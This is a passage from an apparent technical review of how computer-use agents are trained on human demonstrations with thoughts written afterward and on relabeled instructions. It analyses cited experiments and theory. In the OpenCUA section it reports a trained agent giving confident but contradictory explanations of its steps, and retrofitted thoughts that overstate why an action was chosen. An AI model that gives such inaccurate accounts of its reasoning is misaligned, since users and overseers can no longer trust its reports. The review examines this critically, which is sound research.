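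Training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, on the human steps and their new thoughts raised its success rate on a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks from 14.9 to 17.2 percent, or about three more tasks. For every recorded screen, He et al. then had Claude choose an action and give a thought for it nine times, without seeing what the person had done. Training on both these choices and the human steps raised the success rate to 36.0 percent.

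In the added examples, the thought came before the action, but the experiment can't establish that this order makes better training data. The second dataset was also ten times as large, and Claude produced its new actions as well as its new thoughts. The human recordings helped too, since training on the same number of complete runs by Claude gave only 26.2 percent.

Xue and colleagues call their method "Hindsight Reasoning Generation" and say that it treats the executed path as "known future information". In their algorithm, however, the writer of an ordinary thought receives the instruction, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the current screen and action, but no later screens or actions. For the last step, it receives the final screen and has to give visual evidence that the task is complete. The writer therefore has about as much hindsight as in He and colleagues' method, and none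 of the five pipelines clearly shows its writer the whole path.

Recovery runs are an exception. When an agent fails, the pipeline finds the step where it went wrong, restores the computer to its state just before that step, and samples new attempts until one succeeds. The writer then receives a diagnosis of the failure, and must begin the first thought with "Reflection" and explain what went wrong. But the restored screen shows no sign of the failure, because it happened after that point, in a different run. Unless the learner's history includes that run, the learner will be trained to recall a mistake it has no record of.

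A later stage of training uses hindsight to choose the action too. Where a failed run departs from a successful one, the pipeline takes the action from the successful run and has a model write a thought for it, using the screen from the failed run. The agent then learns to prefer this thought and action to what it did in the failed run. For the screen after the mistake, a model writes a thought that describes the unexpected result and a plan to recover from it.

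EvoCUA's final agent succeeded on 56.7 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The initial training, on about 1,000 trajectories with retrofitted thoughts, added 2.6 points, and the later preference training added 3.2. Neither figure isolates the effect of the thoughts, because the actions changed at the same time. Xue and colleagues also found that a large initial dataset made the agent harder to improve later, even when the agent scored well on imitation. They recommend using a small, varied dataset to teach the format and having the agent learn mostly from its own attempts.

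### The next screen and the next minute

Kang and colleagues use a model to infer a thought for each step of an exploratory run from the screen, the action and the screen that followed. After every step has a thought, the model combines the thoughts and actions into an instruction for the whole run.

The writer knows what each tap revealed but not what the user will ask for. Suppose a tap on "Display" opens a page with a switch for dark mode. The thought may say that the agent is opening "Display" to find dark mode, and the instruction may then ask for dark mode. The instruction, thought and action agree because the thought was written to fit the action, and the instruction to fit the thought. A consistency check would find nothing wrong, even if the explorer had opened "Display" without knowing what was there.

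Kang and colleagues also control how hard the instruction is to understand, partly by varying its ambiguity. Greater ambiguity could widen the information gap. A vague request such as "make my phone easier on the eyes" leaves several settings to consider, but the thoughts were written after the agent had already chosen one.

Data made this way can still be useful. Training on 500 trajectories raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 31.0 to 45.7 percent, compared with 37.9 percent for the same number of OS-Genesis trajectories. The pipeline also matches task difficulty to the agent's ability. The ablation experiments test this matching and the control of exploration, but not the effect of hiding the next screen from the writer.

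VideoAgentTrek has to reconstruct actions from video before explaining them. One model finds when someone clicked or typed, and another works out where they clicked or what they typed. GPT-5 then receives the action, the screens before and after it, and the transcript from one minute before the action to one minute after.

The speech only sometimes gives the reason for an action. A presenter who says "now we'll add a chart" before clicking has given a real reason for the click, but a minute later may be describing the finished chart or a problem that nobody could have foreseen. Lu and colleagues ask for a first-person thought of four to eight sentences. The writer may include the visible result of the action, and is told to work in the speech without mentioning a transcript and to avoid hedging. Of the five pipelines, this one comes closest to prescribing the confident thought about the export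 menu, because the writer may know the outcome but must hide where that knowledge came from and must not sound unsure.

Some thoughts explain actions that nobody took, because actions reconstructed from video are sometimes wrong. When people checked 500 reconstructed actions from videos the model had not seen, they judged 65.8 percent to be correct. If the model writing the thoughts is given the wrong button, it will still try to explain why the presenter pressed it, and a fluent explanation makes the error harder to notice.

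Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 26 billion tokens of video data before training it on human demonstrations raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. There was no version of the video data without thoughts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the rest of the data. When the limit was raised from 20 steps to 50, the video-trained agent improved slightly, from 14.1 to 15.8 percent, while the agent trained only on demonstrations did not. Lu and colleagues believe the long video trajectories taught the agent to persist and correct its mistakes. The 50-step result comes from a single run, so the 1.7-point gain is weak evidence for their explanation.

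### Three roles in OpenCUA

OpenCUA divides the work among a reflector, a generator and a summarizer, all Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different prompts. The generator writes the thought from the goal, the action history, the screenshots, the code for the current action and the reflector's comments on earlier steps. Models have trouble matching coordinates to objects on a screen, so Wang and colleagues put a red marker on the click target and add an enlarged image of the area around it.

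The learner's screenshot has no such marker, and it comes from before the pointer moved toward the target, so the pointer's position doesn't reveal the target. The pipeline finds this screenshot by searching backward from the start of that movement for the last visibly different frame.

The thought can reveal what the marker showed, even when the marker is absent from the learner's screenshot. The writer of "click on Tools" saw the marker, but the learner has to produce that text without it. If the instruction mentions Tools, the learner only has to find the word on the screen. But if the instruction asks for an export and the menus are closed, the learner has to reproduce a choice that the marker revealed to the writer.

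The reflector is the model that flags wrong or redundant steps so that training skips them. It also checks whether the action, its description and the thought agree. It describes what changed on the screen if a step is correct and explains the problem if it is bad. The generator receives this explanation when it writes the next thought, so the next step can become an example of noticing and correcting a mistake. Wang and colleagues let their annotators make mistakes to get such examples.

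This preserves part of a search that a direct path would leave out. If a person opens Edit, finds no export command and then opens Tools, the learner can train on the second click and a thought about why Edit was wrong. But the reflector labels the first click using the menu's contents, which the person could see only after clicking, so it may mark a sensible first try as a mistake. If it does, the learner is trained to recover from wrong guesses but not to make a guess that might be wrong.

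The generator and reflector work in a loop, in which the reflector is given the next screen and checks what the generator has written. The result of an action can therefore also influence which thoughts are kept, even if the generator is not given that result directly.

Besides rewriting vague goals, the summarizer scores each trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the goal. A more precise goal can make a thought easier to justify, since the instruction may now include a detail the person chose during the task. It can also make the task easier than the one the person faced. The reasoning for a task cost about 60 cents on average, two-thirds as much as recording the person.

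### A retrofitted thought

One example in the OpenCUA training data comes from a task that involves a document and a web search. The person has to find the first word of the second paragraph, look it up on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. By the fifth step, the person has copied the word "Travelers" and switched to a browser tab with a Google search page. The recorded action is a click on the search box, which still contains an old query, "gpt". These are parts of the thought that the generator wrote for that click:

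| Words in the thought | Could the agent justify them? |
|---|---|
| "the search box contains "gpt"" | Yes, from the screen |
| "I've copied this word to the clipboard" | Yes, from the history |
| "navigate directly to Wikipedia and search there" | Yes, as another way to proceed |
| "the most efficient next action" | No |
| "without any additional steps" | No |
| "I expect the text cursor to be positioned within the box" | Yes, from how search boxes work |

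Most of the thought is a fair account of what an attentive agent could see and remember, but the reason for choosing between the two ways to continue is unjustified. Nothing on the screen shows that one is more efficient than the other, and the claim about additional steps conflicts with the thought's own plan, which includes clearing the old query. The writer knew which option the person had chosen and presented it as the best one.

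The exaggeration does little harm here, since clicking the search box is a good idea anyway. With the eight closed menus, the same sort of sentence would contain a claim about where the export command is.

An agent trained on this data produced similar language while searching. Wang and colleagues show it trying to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right settings page on its fourth step but missed the "Developer mode" switch, which reveals the button for loading a local extension. It went to the Chrome Web Store instead and decided to sign in, writing that this was "a necessary step". Two steps later, after backing out of the sign-in page, it wrote that signing in "wasn't necessary". It returned to the settings page, found the switch on the tenth step and completed the task.

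The agent's explanations were too confident, but it did look elsewhere when something didn't work. Wang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate error correction, so it can't show how often this happens. In their review of failures, they also found agents that repeated an action with no visible effect, sometimes indefinitely, and agents that treated an incorrect edit as successful.

### Effects of the thoughts on OSWorld

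Training on actions alone gave 4.4 percent, and the full method took Qwen2-VL-7B to 18.5 percent with a similar number of trajectories, but it changed more than the thoughts. Three other comparisons by Wang and colleagues are more controlled:

| Comparison | Success rates | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training with short thoughts or with long, reflective ones | 11.5% and 15.3% | Qwen2-VL-7B and 17,000 human trajectories |
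| Training on one format or on a mix of three | 13.1% and 18.5% | The rest of the recipe and the number of training steps |
| Acting without or with a thought at test time | 16.9% and 18.5% | The trained model and a limit of 15 steps |

Both versions used thoughts written afterward, but the success rate rose from 11.5 percent with short thoughts to 15.3 percent with reflective ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reflective thoughts made the agent better at correcting itself, which is plausible, but success rates don't measure self-correction. The reflector also removes bad steps from training. If the version with short thoughts kept those steps, part of the gain came from removing them.

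In the test-time comparison, the same trained model either wrote a thought before each action or went straight to a one-line description of the action. Writing the thought raised the score by 1.6 points, or about six tasks out of 369. That difference is small for this benchmark, on which another OpenCUA model scored between 23.1 and 26.2 percent in three runs under the same 15-step limit. The agent may benefit from training on thoughts but make little use of them when it acts. Adding a description of the screen before the thought lowered the score to 17.6 percent, apparently because the description drew attention to irrelevant objects.

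Mixing formats made the largest difference. Some training examples contained only the action, some a thought and an action, and some a description of the screen as well. Using only the thought-and-action format lowered performance by 5.4 points, more than better thoughts raised it. Wang and colleagues argue that the formats reinforce different connections between what is on the screen, the reasoning and the action.

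The training loss may provide a more specific reason. Once a thought has named the button, the model mostly has to find that button on the screen to predict the action. The choice is made in the thought, where it accounts for a few of the several hundred words the model is trained to predict. An action-only example has no retrofitted thought, so the model has to learn to choose the action directly from the instruction, the history and the screen.

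## What does a goal assigned afterward teach the learner?

Leaving aside any written thoughts, what a learner gets from a relabeled demonstration depends on which instruction the labeler chose and how the explorer tended to behave.

### One run, many instructions

Suppose the explorer in the eight-menu program clicks on Tools and the export command appears. This run fulfils "Open the Tools menu", "Find the export command" and "Open a menu". All three labels are true, but a learner learns something different from each. Given "Open the Tools menu", it practises matching a word in the instruction to a word on the screen. Given "Find the export command", it learns where that command is. Given "Open a menu", it learns to prefer Tools even though the instruction gives no reason to.

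Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, treat the choice of label as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from an agent's behavior what reward it was pursuing. They assume that an agent pursuing task $g$ produces a run $\tau$ with a probability that rises exponentially with the run's total reward $R_g(\tau)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the run belongs to $g$:

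$$q(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\,\frac{e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z(g)}, \qquad Z(g) = \sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{env}}(\tau')\, e^{R_g(\tau')}$$

Here $p(g)$ is how common task $g$ is, and $P_{\text{env}}(\tau')$ is the probability that the environment responds as it does in run $\tau'$, given the actions. $Z(g)$ is large when many possible runs would earn a high reward, so dividing by it gives easy tasks less weight.

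The discount matters because fulfilling an easy request is weak evidence that anyone was trying to fulfil it, as the single click shows. If the reward is 0 for a run that fulfils the instruction and minus infinity otherwise, $Z(g)$ counts the clicks that would have worked, which is one for "Open the Tools menu" and eight for "Open a menu". If the two requests are equally common and are the only candidates, the specific one has a probability of 8/9. Without $Z$, each would have a probability of 1/2, and "Open a menu" would become the label for half of all runs, whatever the explorer clicked.

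Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot whose tasks were different target speeds. They added a constant to the rewards for one task, which does not change how to perform it. Labeling without $Z$ assigned far too many runs to that task, and an agent trained to imitate the labeled runs performed badly. Including $Z$ cancels the constant. The demonstrations came from trained agents, so each run had a purpose to recover, which may not be true of runs from an agent exploring aimlessly.

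In the simplest version of hindsight replay, a goal is one exact final state, so only one label fits each run. When goals are written in ordinary language, several labels can fit the same run, and language models choose among them informally. Ding prompts GPT-4o mini to write a request that a real user might plausibly make, that the run fully satisfies, and that is about as complex as the original. Plausibility is a rough substitute for $p(g)$. The complexity rule should keep out trivial requests, but the procedure doesn't estimate how many other runs would have satisfied the new request. A less demanding request is also more likely to pass the judges, because they check each claim it makes.

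In one of Ding's examples, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that served vegan food and stayed open after 9 pm on Sundays. The city had no Michelin-starred Italian restaurants. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, along with its rating and hours. The judges accepted this instruction because the dropped conditions were "satisfied vacuously" and because the agent had found a restaurant rated at least 4.5, although that rating does not establish that the restaurant is the best-rated one.

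### Instructions shaped by the outcome

The correct response to the original restaurant request was to report that no such place exists. Because a valid relabeled instruction is always achievable, relabeling replaced an example that could have taught the learner to report this with another example of a successful search.

An instruction written in hindsight can also include details that its author saw only at the end of the run, such as the name of the router in Pahuja and colleagues' shopping example. A learner given the name doesn't have to choose a product.

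In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel failed attempts by robots that follow commands in everyday language. They warn that a vision-language model will usually produce some instruction for a run even if the arm only moved by chance. They therefore allow the labeler to output that a run accomplished nothing, and a separate query that checks whether the run fulfils the label can return "unsure". Removing either option reduced the gains from relabeling.

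It is harder to tell whether relabeled instructions resemble what users ask. Ding sorted instructions into 18 types of task by similarity of meaning. The 2,144 relabeled instructions covered 14 types, while the instructions from the 500 successful runs covered 11. Entropy, which measures how evenly the instructions are spread across types, was 2.47 for the relabeled set and 1.83 for the successful runs. Ding concludes that relabeling adds variety rather than just more of the common tasks. But a set four times as large would probably cover more types anyway, and the added types could be tasks that users need or tasks that agents happened to stumble into.

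The human check doesn't settle the question either, because Ding's raters judged whether each run fulfilled its new instruction, not whether anyone would give that instruction.

### The explorer's habit

Once the labels are in place, the effect of imitation follows from counting. Take all the recorded steps with the same history $h$ and the same label $g$. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the learner to choose each action as often as it appears among those steps. An action appears there if the explorer took it and the run later received the label. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive the result with Bayes' rule. In the notation used here, it is:

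$$p_{\text{learner}}(a \mid g, h) = \frac{p_{\text{explorer}}(a \mid h)\; P(g \mid h, a)}{\sum_{a'} p_{\text{explorer}}(a' \mid h)\; P(g \mid h, a')}$$

$P(g \mid h, a)$ is the chance that a run is labeled $g$ after the explorer takes action $a$. The learner thus copies the explorer's action probabilities, reweighted by how often each action led to the goal.

Suppose two routes lead toward a page. Route A reaches it 90 percent of the time, but the explorer takes that route in only 10 percent of runs. Route B reaches it 30 percent of the time, and the explorer takes it in the other 90 percent. Out of 100 runs, 9 reach the page by route A and 27 by route B. These 36 runs receive the label, and a quarter of them use route A:

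$$p_{\text{learner}}(A) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

The learner reaches the page 45 percent of the time, since $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. That is better than the explorer's 36 percent but only half of the 90 percent the learner could achieve by always taking route A. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

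The learner also gets a false picture of route B, because the route works in all 27 demonstrations that use it. The pipeline either relabeled or discarded the 63 runs in which the route failed. Under this instruction, the learner never sees a screen on which route B has failed, so it gets no example of what to do next.

Hindsight Experience Replay can do better on such a problem because it learns the value of each action from both failures and successes, rather than only imitating. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) found that learning values worked better than imitating relabeled actions on goal-reaching tasks. Adding imitation to value learning made performance worse unless they restricted it to actions that, by the agent's estimate, brought it closer to the goal. With that restriction, imitation helped.

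Zhang and Stadie point out that a relabeled action is certain to be a good choice only for reaching the next state. A longer stretch may contain detours, which could be one reason short relabeled stretches worked better than long ones for Su and colleagues.

The labeler's preferences also affect $P(g \mid h, a)$, which combines the chance that the run fulfils $g$ with the chance that the labeler writes $g$ rather than another true description. Suppose route A passes something eye-catching, and the labeler often describes that instead. If only a third of the successful runs on route A are labeled $g$, there are 3 demonstrations of route A for every 27 of route B, and the learner is no better than the explorer. If the share is smaller, the learner is worse than the explorer, even though every label is true.

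### Runs collected under other instructions

The explorer in this example had no instruction. The comparison changes when the runs come from an agent that was following instructions, as Ding's did. Suppose such an agent already knows how to reach the page. When asked for the page, it takes route A 90 percent of the time and succeeds 84 percent of the time. But developers ask for the page in only a tenth of the runs. In the rest, they ask for something else, and the agent always takes route B.

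In the pooled data, only 9 percent of the runs use route A. Relabeling and imitation raise this share to 23 percent, and the new agent reaches the page 44 percent of the time when asked, about half as often as before.

Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) split relabeling and imitation into an averaging step, which mixes the agent's behavior on all tasks, and an improvement step, which favors the actions that led to the goal. Averaging can lower the reward more than the improvement step raises it. In their counterexample, with a single decision and two equally common tasks, one round lowers the reward by about 13 percent. They also prove that further rounds can keep making an agent worse.

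Averaging does the most harm when different tasks include the same situation but require different actions in it. For a web agent, this is more likely on a home page or a row of closed menus than on a checkout form.

Their correction removes the averaging. A second model learns to imitate the same runs without seeing any instruction, so it captures only the pooled habit. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's leaves the part due to success, and multiplying by the original agent's probabilities restores its skill:

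$$p_{\text{new}}(a \mid g, h) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{learner}}(a \mid g, h)}{p_{\text{pooled}}(a \mid h)}\; p_{\text{agent}}(a \mid g, h)$$

In the example, the ratio favors route A by three to one, the same as the ratio of the two routes' success rates. The corrected agent takes route A 96 percent of the time and succeeds 88 percent of the time.

The correction produced a median gain of only 3 percent on an established set of simulated goal-reaching tasks. The median gain was 149 percent when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62 percent when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the usual benchmarks happen to be easy because their data are close to uniform. Data from web agents are unlikely to be as uniform.

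The proof that the corrected method works also requires keeping only runs that the agent would have been almost equally likely to produce under the new task and the original one. If the two probabilities differ by at most a fraction $\epsilon$, the final agent's return is within $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier on $\epsilon$ is nearly 20,000, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is tiny. Eysenbach and colleagues did not apply this restriction in their main experiments.

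Xu and colleagues measured how far real robot runs are from meeting it. At a typical step, the action was nearly as likely under the new instruction as under the old one, with a median ratio of 0.94. But small differences compound over a long run, and the product of the ratios up to a given step had a median of $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$. A filter that required near-equality would probably reject most of the data. Xu and colleagues instead correct for each step separately and accept a small bias.

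### Lucky outcomes

Chance creates a different problem, which *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates with a gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The last never pays exactly 1. An explorer tries all three equally often, and a learner then imitates the runs that paid 1. One-third of those runs come from the gamble, so the learner gambles one-third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not fix this, because losing gambles are never labeled "pays 1".

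Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reach a goal every time only if knowing that a run reached the goal reveals nothing more about how the environment responded to the actions. Route B doesn't meet this condition, because it works 30 percent of the time overall but 100 percent of the time in the relabeled runs.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did and labels each group with its average result. The gamble is then labeled −2.5, so an agent asked for a result of 1 takes the safe action. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 out of a maximum of 1.

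The same idea suggests writing hindsight instructions that describe what the agent controls. A run can fulfil "Check whether the Tools menu has an export command" whether or not the command is there, while "Export my data" fits only the runs in which it was. For an agent that cannot see inside a closed menu, the command's location is much like luck, although this kind of hidden information raises further difficulties.

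### Proofs of improvement

Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the practice of collecting runs, keeping the successful ones and imitating them. Russo proves that this never lowers the success rate if the imitation is exact, and calculates the size of the gain. At each decision, the relative improvement is at least as large as a quantity called action-influence:

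$$\mathcal{I} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the actions' success rates}}{\text{mean of the actions' success rates}}\right)^2$$

The mean and standard deviation are both weighted by how often the explorer takes each action. For the two routes, the standard deviation is 0.18 and the mean is 0.36, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.25. This matches the actual improvement from 36 to 45 percent, which is a relative increase of exactly a quarter.

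The gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the explorer picks between them at random. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible gain. The same may be true of many steps in a web task, where a poor click barely lowers the chance of success because the agent can go back.

Russo's guarantee is consistent with both the counterexamples from 2022 and the gambling game. It compares the learner with whatever produced the data. In the pooled example, 44 percent is better than the 35 percent of all runs that reach the page, but worse than what the agent achieved when asked to reach it. In the gambling game, imitation raises the chance of being paid 1 from 50 to 83 percent, but the label doesn't account for the size of the losses. Russo also analyzes such imperfect definitions of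 success and finds that they can speed up learning or make the agent worse, depending on how well they track the real aim.

Repeating the process helps. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that an agent that keeps imitating its own successes approaches the best behavior possible with the actions it took at the start. Each round multiplies the odds of route A by three:

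| Rounds of imitation | Takes route A | Reaches the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the explorer) | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% |

These figures assume that the agent collects new runs after every round. A pipeline that relabels one fixed collection and trains once stops at 45 percent. Ding's three rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, but they are not a clean test of the theorem, because each round also trained on all the earlier data and so preserved the first explorer's habits. More rounds also can't teach the learner anything the explorer never tried, so if the explorer always takes route B, the learner will too.

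With many goals and repeated rounds of relabeling, the outcome depends on how predictable the environment is. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, analyze methods that repeatedly relabel runs with the goals they reached and imitate those runs. They find near-optimal behavior when the environment is almost deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result. In less deterministic environments, a tiny change in the environment can change performance abruptly. A desktop menu is nearly deterministic, while a live shopping site with changing stock is less so.

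| Result | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Russo | Success no less often than in the runs imitated | One fixed source of runs; success is yes or no and possible from every state; exact imitation |
| Brun and Sun | Over many rounds, the best behavior using actions tried at the start | Finite states and actions; exact updates; some chance of reward from every state |
| Štrupl and colleagues | Near-best behavior on many goals | Finite and almost deterministic environment; for the basic method in the long run, further conditions on the starting states or a unique best policy |
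| Eysenbach and colleagues, corrected method | Near-best behavior on every task | Finite states, actions and tasks; exact imitation; only runs about as likely under the new task |

None of these proofs covers a language model fine-tuned on a few thousand runs with labels that are sometimes wrong. The proofs describe the training target, and a real model may fall short of it or exceed it. It may also have knowledge from its earlier training that the explorer lacked.

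### Valid labels and good demonstrations

Ding offers a theoretical argument for AgentHER called "Unbiasedness under a perfect judge". It concerns an oracle, an ideal policy that can carry out any instruction. According to this proposition, if the judge accepts a run exactly when it is a valid demonstration of its new instruction, then every accepted pair of instruction and run is in the oracle's support, the set of things the oracle has some chance of doing.

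Belonging to this set is a much weaker property than being unbiased. Unbiased data would contain each kind of run as often as the oracle produces it:

$$P_{\text{data}}(\tau \mid g) = p_{\text{oracle}}(\tau \mid g)$$

A perfect judge correctly accepts all 36 runs that reached the page, because each one is a valid demonstration, but 27 of them use route B. If the oracle is the best possible policy, it never takes route B, so those runs are outside its support. If the oracle is allowed to do anything that might work, the proposition holds but does not establish how often a good agent would take each route.

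Ding's proof depends on the looser reading, because it treats any run that happened and fulfils its label as one the oracle could have produced. The code-hosting run, in which the agent filtered its list of issues by date, passes this test as a demonstration of listing all open issues, even though a good agent would have no reason to apply the filter.

Ding presents the proposition as a plausibility argument rather than a guarantee, and adds a bound for imperfect judges. If a share $p$ of the accepted pairs are valid, the gain over training on successes alone is at least $p\Delta - (1-p)\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the gain with a perfect judge and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the harm from a bad pair. With $p = 0.971$, this is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than about 33 times $\Delta$. The calculation assumes that $\Delta$ is positive, so it cannot show that perfectly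 valid labels would help.

The evidence that relabeled demonstrations help comes from Ding's experiment, in which instructions that fit the trajectory beat random ones. Even biased demonstrations can easily produce such a gain when the learner starts out failing at most tasks. The filters may also bring the data closer to what a good agent would do. Ding's pipeline accepted 78.4 percent of ordinary failed runs but only 21.5 percent of those in which the agent repeated one action three or more times. But raters found 38.7 percent of a small sample of rejected pairs valid, so the filters also remove good demonstrations.

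Correcting the frequencies requires data on how often each way of acting fails under the new instruction. Xu and colleagues get this data by having the robot attempt each command several times. Their labeler describes one failed attempt, and a model then scores every attempt in the group against that description. In the example of the two routes, this scoring would record the failures on route B as well as the successes, so training would push the agent toward route A.

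On a physical robot arm that began with no successes, this method reached a 56 percent success rate after 160 attempts, compared with 22 percent for the same kind of reinforcement learning without relabeling. In simulation, it matched the final performance of ordinary training with about a fifth of the attempts. Both results come from combining relabeling with practice on the original command, so they don't show what imitating the relabeled runs alone would have achieved.

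## What can an agent learn from a demonstrator who knew where things were?

Someone who exports data from the same program every Friday goes straight to the right menu. A recording of that click shows a learner what to do but not the knowledge behind it. The information gap is the difference between what the demonstrator knew at a step and what the trained agent will know there. This gap can do harm even if every action is correct and every instruction fits the actions. It differs from lucky outcomes because the demonstrator succeeds every time.

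### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game involving two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. A model then trains on many records of this game. Each record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

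Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that is opened and $o$ its contents. The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the model learns that $P(a) = 1/2$ and that

$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

Both are correct predictions about the expert. The second holds because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so $P(\theta \mid a)$ is 1 for the chosen box.

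Now the model plays the game itself. It picks a box at random and applies the same formula to its own choice, so it becomes certain of finding the prize whichever box it picked. The right probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, which leaves its belief about the prize unchanged:

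$$P(o = \text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o = \text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction with a lawn sprinkler. If a farmer usually waters more at some times of year than at others, seeing the sprinkler run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, but you learn nothing about the season by turning it on for ten minutes yourself.

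The two ways of reasoning also differ after a wrong guess. A model that treats its choice as an intervention updates its belief using only what was in the box:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta)$$

A deluded model also multiplies this by $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have opened that box if the prize were at $\theta$.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Without the extra factor, the formula makes it certain that the prize is in box 2. With the factor, the formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never opens a box with a frog in it. So the training records don't determine what the model will do next, no matter how many there are.

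Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning a model on a desired goal causes the same error. A person sets the goal without knowing $\theta$, but the model treats the goal as information about $\theta$. Instructions written in hindsight can cause this mistake too. Since valid hindsight instructions are always achievable, a model can learn to treat "Export my data" as proof that the command exists, even though a user who types those words may only be hoping that it does.

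### Losing and growing more certain

A longer game shows how self-delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. One pays out 75 percent of the time, and the other four pay out 25 percent of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and plays each of the others 10 percent of the time. The imitators played twenty rounds without knowing which machine was best.

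Two of the three imitators that treated their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. One of them played the same machine in nineteen rounds, although it paid out only five times. The three imitators that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines early on, and by the end all three were mostly playing the best one.

The probabilities explain why losing did not help. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine when it is the best one as when another machine is. A loss is only three times as likely on a poor machine as on the best one. When an imitator mistakes its own choice for the expert's and then loses, it multiplies the odds that the machine is the best one by six for the choice and divides them by three for the loss, so each losing round doubles those odds.

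Ortega and colleagues argue that recorded demonstrations cannot correct this without further assumptions. The learner would need to see what the expert would do after the learner's own choice. If the learner opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the rest of the record is useless. Another record that begins with box 1 is no substitute, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that game. A live expert could help by watching the learner play and pointing out the right action at each step.

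### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a teacher sees the full state $s$ of the environment and a student sees only a part of it, $o = f(s)$. Weihs and colleagues prove that a student who imitates perfectly learns the teacher's average behavior over all the states that look the same to the student:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid f(s) = o\big]$$

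The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's. It vanishes if the teacher would do the same thing in all the states that look the same to the student. Otherwise, the student learns an average of the teacher's actions across those states, which can be worse than anything a sensible agent would do with the student's information.

One of their examples has four doors. The first opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. The other three need no code, and one gives a reward of 2 while the other two give −2. A teacher who knows which door is best always opens it. A student who can't tell the three apart learns to open one of them at random, for an average reward of −2/3. The student would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never enters it. In experiments on this task, imitation alone scored −0.59. A method that imitates the teacher only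 where the student could reproduce the teacher's choices, and learns from rewards elsewhere, scored 1.

Many programs have an equivalent of the first door, such as a box for searching commands by name. Searching is slower than opening the right menu but far safer than guessing. Someone who knows the right menu has no reason to use the box, so their demonstrations will not teach an agent to use it.

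Another example is a corridor with the goal at one end. The student starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. A good strategy is to walk one way until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher knows where the goal is and heads straight for it. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's advice is to step left or right with equal probability, so the student wanders until it sees an end. If the corridor extends ten squares each way and the student can see one square ahead, the good strategy takes 19 steps on average, while the wandering student takes 91.

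This student at least gets advice wherever it goes. A fixed set of recordings contains only the teacher's walks, each of which goes in a single direction. A student trained on those recordings that remembers its first step would learn to keep going the same way. It would reach the wrong end half the time, having never seen anyone turn around.

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, training 25 students for each combination of how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when they and the teacher could see the same distance. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences did not always produce the worst students. So a demonstrator who knows more can be worse to imitate, even if the demonstrations look more efficient.

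### When the run reveals what the demonstrator knew

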